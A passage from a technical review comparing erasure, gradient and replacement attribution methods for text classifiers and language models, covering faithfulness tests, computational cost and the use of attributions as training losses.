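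Similar accuracy doesn't make the old and new models interchangeable either. In the earlier example, "stepping" and "stone" always occur together and a classifier uses only "stone". Training on erased inputs will include texts where "stone" is missing and "stepping" remains, so the classifier will learn to use "stepping" as well. Leave-one-out then gives both words a score of zero. Those scores are correct for the new classifier, because either word is enough, but the zero for "stone" is wrong for the old one.

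Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, try to avoid retraining. Missingness bias is a systematic shift towards certain labels when parts of the input are missing. They measure it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model predicts each label on altered inputs and on intact ones. If a classifier labels half of all intact texts positive but 90% of shortened ones, the divergence is

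$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

Their method, MCal, leaves the model's weights unchanged and corrects its logits $z$ with a linear formula, $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on an altered input matches the model's prediction on the intact one. For three labels, $W$ and $b$ contain only 12 numbers in total, and the fitting problem has no false optima. MCal works better with a separate correction for each proportion of missing words.

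Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, tables and text. For text, they used Llama-3.1-8B, an open decoder model, to answer medical exam questions. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, and they concluded that the bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs.

That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. If 60% of texts are positive, the best guess for a blank text is "positive", yet the measure assigns a bias of 0.51 to a model that always makes that guess. Madsen and colleagues treated the same behaviour as a sign of success. Correcting the logits also doesn't always change an explanation. With two labels, stretching or shifting the difference between the logits by the same amount for every shortened text can't change the order in which leave-one-out ranks the words. Sridhar and colleagues report their improvement in LIME and SHAP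 for brain scans, not text. MCal also needs the model's logits, which some commercial services don't provide.

Another way to avoid retraining the model is to have a second model rewrite the text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses this approach to test attributions for text generators. The second model changes words in the order the attribution ranks them, and the test measures how much of the text must change before the prediction flips. For generators fine-tuned on two film-review datasets, rankings by gradient norm needed the fewest changes. On a dataset of news topics, no method consistently beat choosing words at random.

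A developer can also avoid the mismatch by training the model with missing words from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs that learned to write by filling in masked tokens. This kind of training can mask any share of the tokens, from none to all. The mask token therefore has a learned meaning in the model people use, and nobody has to retrain it to compute attributions.

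Steerling-8B's developer, Guide Labs, reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't isolate how masking affects performance, because the model has other interpretability features too. Guide Labs also acknowledges that two equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same input. Its method represents a missing word the same way in every training run, but different runs still produce different parameters, so an attribution can depend on the random seed even when the model has been trained on inputs altered in the same way.

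## Which family is more faithful

No family is the most faithful on every kind of test. Erasure usually beats gradients on film reviews when the test removes words, while some gradient methods do much better in a test that compares translations. On other tasks, the ranking changes from model to model. The evidence for replacement is the weakest, partly because few comparisons include it.

### Grading erasure by erasing words

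Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both remove words, which can favour erasure methods. In Pham and colleagues' tests, each method won when the grading resembled it.

The advantage isn't guaranteed, because most tests remove many words together and words interact. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) cites a 2020 comparison by Atanasova and colleagues in which gradient methods were the best at finding the words whose removal most hurt the performance of classifiers such as BERT.

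Removal tests also have the out-of-distribution problem. Crothers and colleagues describe a positive review containing "The beautiful images and solemn words", which their classifier rates as 99% likely to be positive. Integrated gradients ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Masking all three lowers the probability to 72%, but masking "The" and "and" as well raises it to 95%, although the only word left is "words". The same ranking would therefore score much better in a test that removes three words than in one that removes five.

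### Comparing translations instead

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, evaluate attribution methods without removing any of the input. They give a multilingual classifier an English text and its translation, and check whether a method gives high scores to corresponding words in both. The inputs are ordinary sentences, so neither should be unfamiliar to the model.

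Software first matches each English word to its translation and adds up the scores of the matching words. For example, the German for "8pm" is "20 Uhr", so the German score for "8pm" is the sum of the scores for "20" and "Uhr". The result is the Spearman correlation between the English scores and these sums, averaged over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. Zaman and Belinkov used multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a similar model, both trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

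The table shows their results for attributing the top label's score. "Mean" averages the numbers for a word's embedding and keeps the sign, while "L2" drops the sign. Occlusion erases one piece of the input at a time.

| Method | Agreement across translations | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.06 | 0.295 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.72 | 0.315 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.19 | 0.304 |
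| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.61 | 0.310 |
| Plain gradient, L2 | 0.57 | 0.316 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.290 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.23 | 0.291 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.297 |
| Layer activation, L2 | 0.70 | 0.311 |

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that gradient methods are usually more faithful than perturbation methods, but the table mixes signed and unsigned scores. Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME give signed scores, while the gradient methods that clearly outperform them give unsigned ones. When the signs are kept, gradient times input scores 0.06 and integrated gradients 0.19, about the same range as the perturbation methods. A fair comparison would also test the absolute values of the occlusion scores. Without that test, the gap may come more from dropping the sign than from using gradients.

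A bigger problem is that layer activation came second in the translation test. This method scores a word by the size of the network's internal values at that word and ignores the model's output, so it can't explain why the model chose one label over another. Any score that stays stable across languages evidently does well on the test, even if it isn't faithful.

Inconsistent scores can also come from the model rather than the attribution method. Averaged over all methods, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.41 for the four main languages but only 0.14 for Thai, where the classifiers were less accurate. The attributions may be worse in Thai, or the model may really rely on different words in a language it handles badly.

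Comprehensiveness scores barely differed between methods, with a standard deviation of 0.01 compared with 0.25 for the translation test. Zaman and Belinkov blame noise from unfamiliar inputs, and say this noise unfairly favours perturbation methods. But in the table above, occlusion has the lowest comprehensiveness, and layer activation scores better than all three perturbation methods. These figures fit the noise explanation better than the claim that the noise favours perturbation methods.

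### Planting the evidence

Another approach is to build a dataset in which the right answer is known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this in two steps. They first changed the labels at random, keeping each with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. A model that relies on the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most

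$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r)$$

They then added a cue that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every positive example. With $r = 0.5$, a model can reach at most 50% accuracy without the cue, so a model that reaches 95% must be using it.

Randomising the labels matters because a model may not use a planted cue if another feature predicts the label equally well. Zhou and colleagues checked an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. They found that a model could classify the pictures accurately from the animal alone, so the claim that a correct attribution must highlight only the background was wrong.

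They tested gradients, LIME and SHAP on photographs of birds, using 100 image classifiers, about 70 of which passed 95% accuracy. SHAP, an erasure method, did best, putting on average 69% of its attribution inside the region that held the cue. That region covered 40% of the image, so random scores would have put about 40% there. No method was consistently close to 100%. SHAP also did better when the watermarks were more visible, but people most need help finding cues they would otherwise miss.

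The methods often detected a watermark's influence better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. If a classifier labels a photograph negative because the watermark is missing, the correct attribution is the empty area where it would have been. LIME hides parts of the image, which can remove a watermark but can't easily add one. In text, a missing word has no position to score. If a classifier labels a review negative because it never says "superb", erasing the words it does contain won't directly reveal that.

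For text, Zhou and colleagues tested attention rather than gradients or erasure. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier's accuracy exceeded 97%, so it had to be using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

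Zhou and colleagues also tested models that must first select some words and then classify using only those. All but one selected the articles almost perfectly, so the task was possible. When the researchers added other articles that didn't depend on the label, the models sometimes selected those too.

The image results somewhat support erasure, but they may not apply to text. Hiding part of a photograph is different from deleting a word, and a watermark is easier to isolate than the meaning of a sentence.

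### Removing words and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test that Pham and colleagues used. ROAR trains a new model on texts with gaps, so unfamiliar inputs can no longer explain a drop in accuracy.

ROAR measures how much information the removed words held for any model, whereas a faithful attribution should identify the words a particular model used. Zhou and colleagues object that the two can differ when features are interchangeable. Suppose every positive review contains both "superb" and "unmissable", and the original classifier uses only "superb". A correct attribution ranks "superb" first. ROAR then removes "superb" and trains a new classifier, which learns to use "unmissable" and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct attribution a low score.

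The positions of the masked words can also reveal the label. Suppose an attribution method always picks the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. If the test masks those words, a new classifier can predict the label from the mask's position, so its accuracy would stay high even if the removed words had mattered.

The ROAR results for text don't establish which family is more faithful. Pham and colleagues found little difference between leave-one-out and input marginalisation in comparisons that included no gradient method. Zaman and Belinkov cite an earlier retraining study by Madsen and others, which found that the faithfulness of attribution methods depended on both the task and the model.

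### Softer removal

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, kept the removal test but changed how it removes words. The usual test ignores the scores of words below the cutoff and treats all words above it alike. Two attributions with "like" and "movie" as their top two words therefore get the same result, even if they rank those words in opposite order.

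Soft erasure uses all the scores. If a token has a score $a$ between 0 and 1, soft sufficiency keeps each number in its embedding with probability $a$ and sets the rest to zero. Soft comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability $1-a$. For a token with a score of 0.9 and 768 embedding numbers, soft sufficiency keeps about 691 numbers and soft comprehensiveness keeps about 77.

Write $\Delta$ for the fall in the model's confidence, counting a rise as 0, and $\Delta_0$ for the fall when every embedding is zero. The normalised measures are

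$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{removed}}}{\Delta_0} \qquad \text{soft sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{kept}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher is better for both soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 on the full text and 0.50 with all embeddings set to zero, a drop of 0.40. If confidence is 0.70 after soft removal, soft comprehensiveness is $0.20/0.40 = 0.5$. If confidence is 0.80 when the test keeps embedding entries in proportion to the attribution scores, soft sufficiency is $1 - 0.10/0.40 = 0.75$.

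To check whether this was an improvement, Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity, which is how often a measure ranks a real attribution above random scores for the same text. An uninformative measure would do so about half the time. They tested attention and gradient-type methods on four classification datasets, using BERT and two similar models.

| Measure | Usual version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
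| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better, but three of the four averages are below 0.5. Ties may explain part of this. If confidence doesn't fall for either attribution, both comprehensiveness scores are 0, and diagnosticity counts the tie as a failure. Even so, a soft comprehensiveness score only slightly above chance is a weak basis for choosing between methods. Soft erasure also produces embeddings that match no real word, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs remains.

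Huang and Chan found another flaw. Soft erasure uses the size of the scores to decide how much text to keep, so a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test. On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while the ordinary gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, better than every method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 tokens and scored 0.138. The others scored between 0.032 and 0.089.

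Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, which they choose separately for each attribution so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.64, 0.04 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The first keeps 0.72 tokens on average and the second keeps 1.2. For $\pi = 0.4$, the first method needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which turns its scores into 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

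This removes an unfair advantage, but most methods still beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5, which means keeping or removing more than half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

### Scores from different models

Even a fair comparison of methods on one model doesn't justify comparisons between models. Crothers and colleagues masked words in order of their integrated-gradients scores until the predicted label changed. Their measure, fidelity, is 100% minus the average percentage of words they had to mask. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets.

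BERT and RoBERTa detected toxic language in Wikipedia comments almost equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but their fidelity scores were 30.4 and 11.8. Fidelity differed mainly because RoBERTa's label never changed for 86% of the comments, however many words were masked, compared with 9% for BERT.

This doesn't mean that RoBERTa is harder to explain. About 91% of the comments weren't toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment will rarely make it toxic. Keeping the same answer is arguably the better behaviour, yet the measure penalises RoBERTa for it.

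Training can also change measured fidelity. Crothers and colleagues trained the classifiers on examples altered to fool them. When they trained RoBERTa on one type of attack using another set of online comments, fidelity on unaltered comments rose from 5.0 to 86.9. The attribution method stayed the same, so the rise mostly reflects how the classifier responds to masked text.

Crothers and colleagues still consider removal tests useful for comparing explanations of the same model. But if integrated gradients scores high on one model and LIME scores low on another, the difference is no evidence about which method is better.

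### Results on text generators

Huang and Chan's deletion and insertion tests give the clearest recent comparison of erasure and gradients. The deletion test removes words in steps of 5%, highest-ranked first, and records how often the model's answer changes. The insertion test adds words in the same order and records how often the answer still differs from the original. So a good ranking should get a high deletion score and a low insertion score.

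The erasure method here is Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero inside the network and measures the effect. The table compares it with four gradient methods on Llama-3.1-8B: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. IMDb and SST-2 contain film reviews, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions.

| Dataset and test | Value Zeroing | Best gradient method | Random |
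|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, deletion (higher is better) | 0.262 | 0.196 | 0.177 |
| IMDb, insertion (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.124 | 0.172 |
| SST-2, deletion | 0.346 | 0.306 | 0.287 |
| SST-2, insertion | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.258 |
| BoolQ, deletion | 0.249 | 0.296 | 0.229 |
| BoolQ, insertion | 0.190 | 0.099 | 0.209 |

Value Zeroing wins all four comparisons on film reviews but loses both comparisons on BoolQ, where all four gradient methods beat it. The same is true of Mistral-7B. The better family depends on the task, which an average over the three datasets would hide.

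Averages are also misleading in Huang and Chan's corrected soft tests. Across five datasets, Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, at 0.919 on the first model and 0.520 on the second. But soft comprehensiveness can exceed 1 if partial removal changes the output more than zeroing the whole text does. On the first model, BoolQ scores ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, while no score on the other datasets was above 0.82, so BoolQ dominated the average. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average falls to 0.550, and Value Zeroing rises from eighth of nine to first, with 0.568.

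Grad-ELLM's lead on the other model was small, where DeepLIFT reached 0.517 and random scores reached 0.499. Huang and Chan had also tuned Grad-ELLM on the same measures. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Grad-ELLM again had the best corrected comprehensiveness, but three of the four ordinary gradient methods scored below random.

Another version of the test keeps the attention weights from the original text, so the model can't redirect its attention after the change. This isolates what a token contributes through its content. In this version, Grad-ELLM ranked only seventh out of nine on average comprehensiveness for one of the two smaller models. A method's rank can therefore depend on whether the test lets attention change.

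ReAGent, the replacement method, did little better than random scores in the deletion and insertion tests. These tests didn't evaluate replacement fairly, because Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 steps to save time, far fewer than Zhao and Shan's version had needed.

Pramanik and colleagues report much larger differences in favour of their own method, HETA. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter generator, HETA scored 10.3 for soft comprehensiveness on the sentence-completion task that Zhao and Shan had used, and the next-best method scored 2.05. But they used the uncorrected soft measures, so some of the lead could come from larger attribution scores. HETA also has a masking term, and the test itself uses masking.

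The order of the methods also varies across the other rows of their results. Their text describes ReAGent as consistently second, but integrated gradients beat it in five of six comparisons on GPT-J, and again on Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model. On Llama-3.1-70B, ReAGent won five of six. The Llama figures look odd, though, because integrated gradients has a soft comprehensiveness of exactly 0.13 on three datasets, and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, has exactly −1.48 on all three.

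Pramanik and colleagues also built a test that resembles planted evidence. They placed part of an unrelated story before a science passage that answers a question, and subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the passage. HETA scored 4.80 on GPT-J and integrated gradients scored −0.34. By their definition, the attribution over the whole text adds up to 1, so no score should exceed 1. Even with correct figures, the test would depend on the model using the passage, but the model might have answered from what it learned in training.

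### Findings that hold and findings that reverse

The most consistent result is that erasure beats gradient methods on film reviews. LIME beat the gradient on DeYoung and colleagues' BERT-based classifier, signed leave-one-out beat integrated gradients on Madsen and colleagues' RoBERTa models, and Value Zeroing beat the gradient methods on Llama and Mistral in the tests above. These results cover several kinds of model and erasure method, but all come from removal tests. On Huang and Chan's corrected soft comprehensiveness, Value Zeroing did worse than all four gradient methods on film reviews for one of the two models.

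Studies on BoolQ have produced opposite results about which family is more faithful. Hase and colleagues found that LIME had much higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients on BERT, while Huang and Chan found that gradient methods beat Value Zeroing on Llama and Mistral. The models, erasure methods and tests all differ, so it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal.

Whether scores keep their sign can matter more than which family they come from, but the better option depends on the test. In Madsen and colleagues' removal test, keeping the sign helped leave-one-out and integrated gradients. Confidence falls fastest when the test removes words that support the label, and unsigned scores don't separate these from words that count against it. In the translation test, dropping the sign helped integrated gradients and gradient times input. A comparison is therefore unreliable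 if it uses signed scores for one family and unsigned scores for another.

The best results for replacement come from the people who proposed it. Independent tests have mostly failed to reproduce the advantage, apart from Pham and colleagues' experiment with LIME.

### A test that could separate the families

A better experiment would insert words into ordinary texts and randomise the labels, as Zhou and colleagues did with articles. The training set should include texts with and without each inserted word. Erasing the word would then produce a kind of text the model was trained on, so the out-of-distribution objection would not apply to that word.

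The planted words should also create the situations in which each family is likely to fail:

| What determines the label | Methods likely to give a score near zero |
|---|---|
| Either of two words, when the text contains both | Leave-one-out |
| A word that its neighbours make easy to guess | Replacement that uses the context |
| A single word, when the model is almost certain of its answer | Plain gradient and gradient times input |
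| The absence of a word | Any method that scores only the words present |

The easy-to-guess word could be "stone", which would follow "stepping" in 95% of texts and alone determine the label. The remaining texts would contain one word without the other, so the model could learn which one matters. A faithful attribution should then give "stone" a high score even though a language model could predict it from "stepping".

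A comparison should give each method the same number of model runs, treat the signs of the scores the same way, and use several models trained with different random seeds. It should also include random scores and a method that ignores the output, such as layer activation. If either did well, the test would be measuring something other than faithfulness.

Such a test would show which methods can find a simple cue under known conditions, but not how they rank on a question whose answer depends on several sentences, where nobody can determine the model's reasoning in advance.

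## What each family costs

The methods need very different numbers of model runs in ordinary use. This hardly matters for one short review, but it can rule a method out for long prompts, or for training, where the software has to compute new attributions at every step.

### Counting passes

A forward pass computes the output from the input, and a backward pass computes the derivatives. For one explanation of a 200-token input, typical counts are:

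| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out | 201 | 0 |
| LIME or Kernel SHAP | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Replacement, ten fillers per token | about 2,000, plus 200 language-model calls | 0 |

The 201 passes for leave-one-out include one for the intact text. An analyst can change the counts for integrated gradients and for the last two rows. With the 791 fillers per word that Kim and colleagues averaged, replacement would take about 158,000 classifier passes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted their linear model to as few as 32 ablations.

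A backward pass that only has to reach the embeddings takes roughly as much compute as a forward pass, so 50 steps of integrated gradients take about as much as 100 forward passes. Leave-one-out takes about twice that on 200 tokens, but only 21 forward passes on a 20-token sentence.

### Batching, memory and access

The 201 versions of the text don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process many at once. Leave-one-out takes four rounds in batches of up to 64. Integrated gradients can batch its steps too, but beam search and ReAGent can't run all their steps together, because each step depends on scores from earlier steps.

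A backward pass needs more memory than a forward pass. When running only a forward pass, the software can discard each layer's internal values once the next layer has used them. A backward pass uses those values again, so the software has to store or recompute them. In a network with 32 layers, storing one list of 4,096 two-byte numbers per token per layer takes about 52 MB for 200 tokens and 2.6 GB for 10,000. Real networks need several such lists per token per layer.

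Removal works through a paid API, without access to the model's weights, but the analyst pays for every altered copy of the input. Leave-one-out on a 10,000-token prompt sends 10,000 copies, or about 100 million tokens, which would cost $100 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens. Some services return text without probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate each probability by sending the same input repeatedly. With 100 answers per version, the standard error is about 0.05 for a probability near 0.5, and a 200-token input takes 20,100 requests (201 versions, including the original).

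### Long prompts and long answers

If a prompt doubles in length, leave-one-out needs twice as many passes and each pass takes at least twice as much compute, so the total compute at least quadruples. Integrated gradients can use the same number of steps, so its compute grows only because each pass is longer.

Scoring larger pieces of text takes fewer passes. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran three perturbation methods on whole sentences instead of tokens, which typically cut the running time by a factor of 20 to 50. Each token received its sentence's score. This puts the methods at a disadvantage in tests that rank tokens, because they can't rank an important number above the other words in its sentence.

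An analyst can also work in stages. For a document with 50 paragraphs of eight sentences each, removing every sentence in turn takes 401 passes. Removing each paragraph in turn, then each sentence in the top three paragraphs, takes 75. But if two paragraphs state the same fact, neither may reach the top three, and the analyst would then never test their sentences.

Leave-one-out can score every answer token separately without extra passes, because one forward pass over an altered prompt and the original answer gives the probability of each token. A gradient method needs a backward pass for each answer token to do the same. It needs only one to score the answer as a whole, since the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is the sum of their gradients.

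Pan and colleagues applied their baseline methods to one answer token at a time and averaged the results. They say integrated gradients can take over 10 hours for a 5,000-token answer, but using a single target summed over the answer tokens would probably avoid much of that time.

### FlashTrace and its rivals

FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues introduced for models that reason at length before answering, doesn't use gradients. It builds on Information Flow Routes (IFR), an earlier method that measures how much each token contributes to the vectors inside the network. If $Y$ is the vector for an answer token and $Z$ is a source token's contribution to it, the score is

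$$\max\big(0,\ \|Y\|_1 - \|Y - Z\|_1\big)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the numbers in a vector. The absolute values prevent the scores for separate answer tokens from simply adding up, so IFR repeats the calculation for each one. FlashTrace adds the answer tokens' vectors together first and scores each source token once against the total. If answer token $i$ gives source token $j$ an attention weight of $\alpha_{ij}$, and $v_j$ is the source's transformed value vector, its total contribution is

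$$\sum_i \alpha_{ij}v_j = v_j\sum_i \alpha_{ij}$$

The software therefore multiplies each long vector by a single number, however many tokens the answer has. Suppose three answer tokens give a source weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and $v_j = (2, -1)$. The weights sum to 0.6, so the total contribution is 0.6 × (2, −1) = (1.2, −0.6). If the answer tokens' vectors add up to (3, 1), their sum has an L1 norm of 4. Subtracting the contribution leaves (1.8, 1.6), which has an L1 norm of 3.4, so the score is 4 − 3.4 = 0.6.

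Adding the vectors first can lose information because opposite ones cancel out. Pan and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments, but they warn that FlashTrace can miss key evidence when many tokens each contribute a little.

With a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token response, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while IFR, the fastest baseline, took over 38 minutes. The machine had five GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The advantage was much smaller in a test with longer contexts, which used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

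| Method | Time at 2,048 tokens | Time at 4,096 tokens | RISE at 4,096 tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.19 s | 2.63 s | 0.232 |
| IFR | 5.10 s | 12.71 s | 0.040 |
| FlashTrace | 3.58 s | 9.12 s | 0.025 |

RISE masks the top-ranked tokens in steps and measures the area under the curve of the model's probability for its original response. AttnLRP needs only a modified backward pass and was the fastest method, but it did far worse on RISE.

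FlashTrace can run further passes to trace importance through the model's reasoning. If the final answer draws 20% of its importance from the prompt and 80% from the reasoning, and the reasoning draws half of its importance from the prompt, another pass adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the prompt's share. On MoreHopQA, another set of multi-step questions, the extra pass only changed RISE from 0.127 to 0.128. Tracing every reasoning token separately gave a better RISE of 0.116 but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

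Memory is another constraint, because FlashTrace normally stores every layer's attention weights. On a four-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, recomputing them as needed cut peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB and increased the runtime from 1.98 to 2.81 seconds.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, explains the whole response with two forward passes and one backward pass. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-sequence symbol. The backward pass replaces each derivative with a secant slope, the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input. For the saturated function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, the secant slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5. Multiplying it by the change in $x$ gives a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients, without averaging over a path. Across the network, the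 token scores add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability.

On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.16, or 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per example. Peak memory was 18.8 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.5 GB for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks, though the test masks tokens with the same symbol that DeltaTrace uses for its reference.

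*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves work by reusing one calculation for every part of the answer. The method, which is for models that read images as well as text, computes a matrix of direct scores between all pairs of tokens, then uses a formula to add the contributions of all indirect paths. For example, a source might score 0.1 directly for the answer and 0.5 for a reasoning token, which in turn scores 0.4 for the answer. If longer paths are not discounted, the source's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The matrix grows with the square of the number of tokens, so 10,000 tokens need 100 million entries.

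Second derivatives make HETA slower. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 512 tokens on a six-billion-parameter model. Using squared gradients instead cut this to 240 seconds but lowered their faithfulness score from 0.61 to 0.52. These times are useful only for comparing versions of HETA, because they seem too short. HETA's masking term should need 512 passes per input, which would mean over 1,100 passes a second, far too many for a model of that size on one GPU.

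### The cost inside training

Every update to a model's parameters changes its attributions, so a loss that includes attributions requires recomputing them at each step. Three epochs of training on 10,000 texts require 30,000 attributions. If each text has 200 tokens, full leave-one-out adds 6 million forward passes and as many backward passes.

Training also has to differentiate the attribution with respect to the parameters. For a gradient method, this requires a second derivative. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and its output is $F = \theta^2 e$, where $e$ is the embedding. The gradient with respect to $e$ is $\theta^2$. Training the model to reduce that gradient requires its derivative with respect to $\theta$, which is $2\theta$.

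Using a gradient attribution as a training target requires differentiating through the backward pass that computes it. A training step then needs roughly two to three times the usual compute, and more memory. Some fast attention code doesn't support differentiating twice, so the model may also have to use a slower version.

Integrated gradients multiplies that extra work by the number of steps. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, cite an earlier study in which it made training take up to 30 times as long, even with gradients flowing back through only part of the network. Their alternative, expected gradients, averages over random baselines $x'$ from the training data and random points $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

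$$\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

With one random draw per example, this adds one gradient call to each training step. Erion and colleagues found that one draw was enough because the noise averages out over many steps, but they tested it on images, gene data and health records, not text. The noise also doesn't fully average out if the loss squares the scores. For example, draws of 1 and −1 average to 0, but each produces a squared penalty of 1, so training penalises the noise as well as the attribution.

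Training on an erasure score needs no second derivatives, because the score $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$ is a difference between two ordinary outputs. Each removal adds one forward and one backward pass, so sampling one removal per example roughly doubles the compute per step.

Replacement needs the same two passes for every filler. But the language model that suggests the fillers doesn't change during training, so training can reuse suggestions saved in advance. For 10,000 texts of 200 tokens each, this reduces the calls to that model over three rounds of training from 6 million to 2 million.

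### Predicting attributions with a second network

Amortisation moves most of the computation to an earlier stage. A developer runs a compute-intensive attribution method on a set of texts and trains a second network to predict the resulting attributions from the text alone. Explaining a new text then takes one pass through that network.

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict Shapley values. They found that estimates from few passes depended heavily on the random seed, and the top-ranked words often had little overlap between runs, especially for longer texts. Stable estimates took thousands of passes. Their network, trained on estimates from many passes, predicted scores up to 60 times faster than traditional methods and gives the same scores every time for the same text.

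Those scores can still be wrong because the network learns from estimates that contain sampling error and adds its own prediction error. It may also do worst on unusual texts, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to understand.

The saving also depends on how many explanations people need. If a developer runs 2,000 passes on each of 5,000 training texts, the preparation takes 10 million passes. Kernel SHAP uses 1,000 passes per text, so the preparation saves computation only after about 10,000 explanations, not counting the computation needed to train the second network.

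Amortisation is a poor fit for an explanation loss. The predicted attributions go out of date as the classifier changes. They also come from a separate network that sees only the text, so a penalty on them gives no gradient for the classifier's parameters.

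## How each family becomes a training loss

An explanation loss therefore needs attributions computed from the model in training. Erion and colleagues write the general form as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta, x)\big)$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\lambda$ is the weight of the added term. $\Phi$ is the attribution method, $x$ is the input, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that turns the attribution scores into one number. $\Omega$ can push some scores towards zero, pull them towards a target, or make related features score alike. The choice of $\Phi$ matters because a change to the model that lowers one method's scores may raise another's.

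### Shrinking the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the gradient at features that people had marked as irrelevant. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if feature $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat{y}_{nk}$ be the predicted probability of label $k$. They added this term to the usual loss:

$$\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

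An example with no marked features adds nothing to the gradient penalty, so annotators don't have to cover the whole dataset. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because a relevant feature can rightly have a small gradient when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

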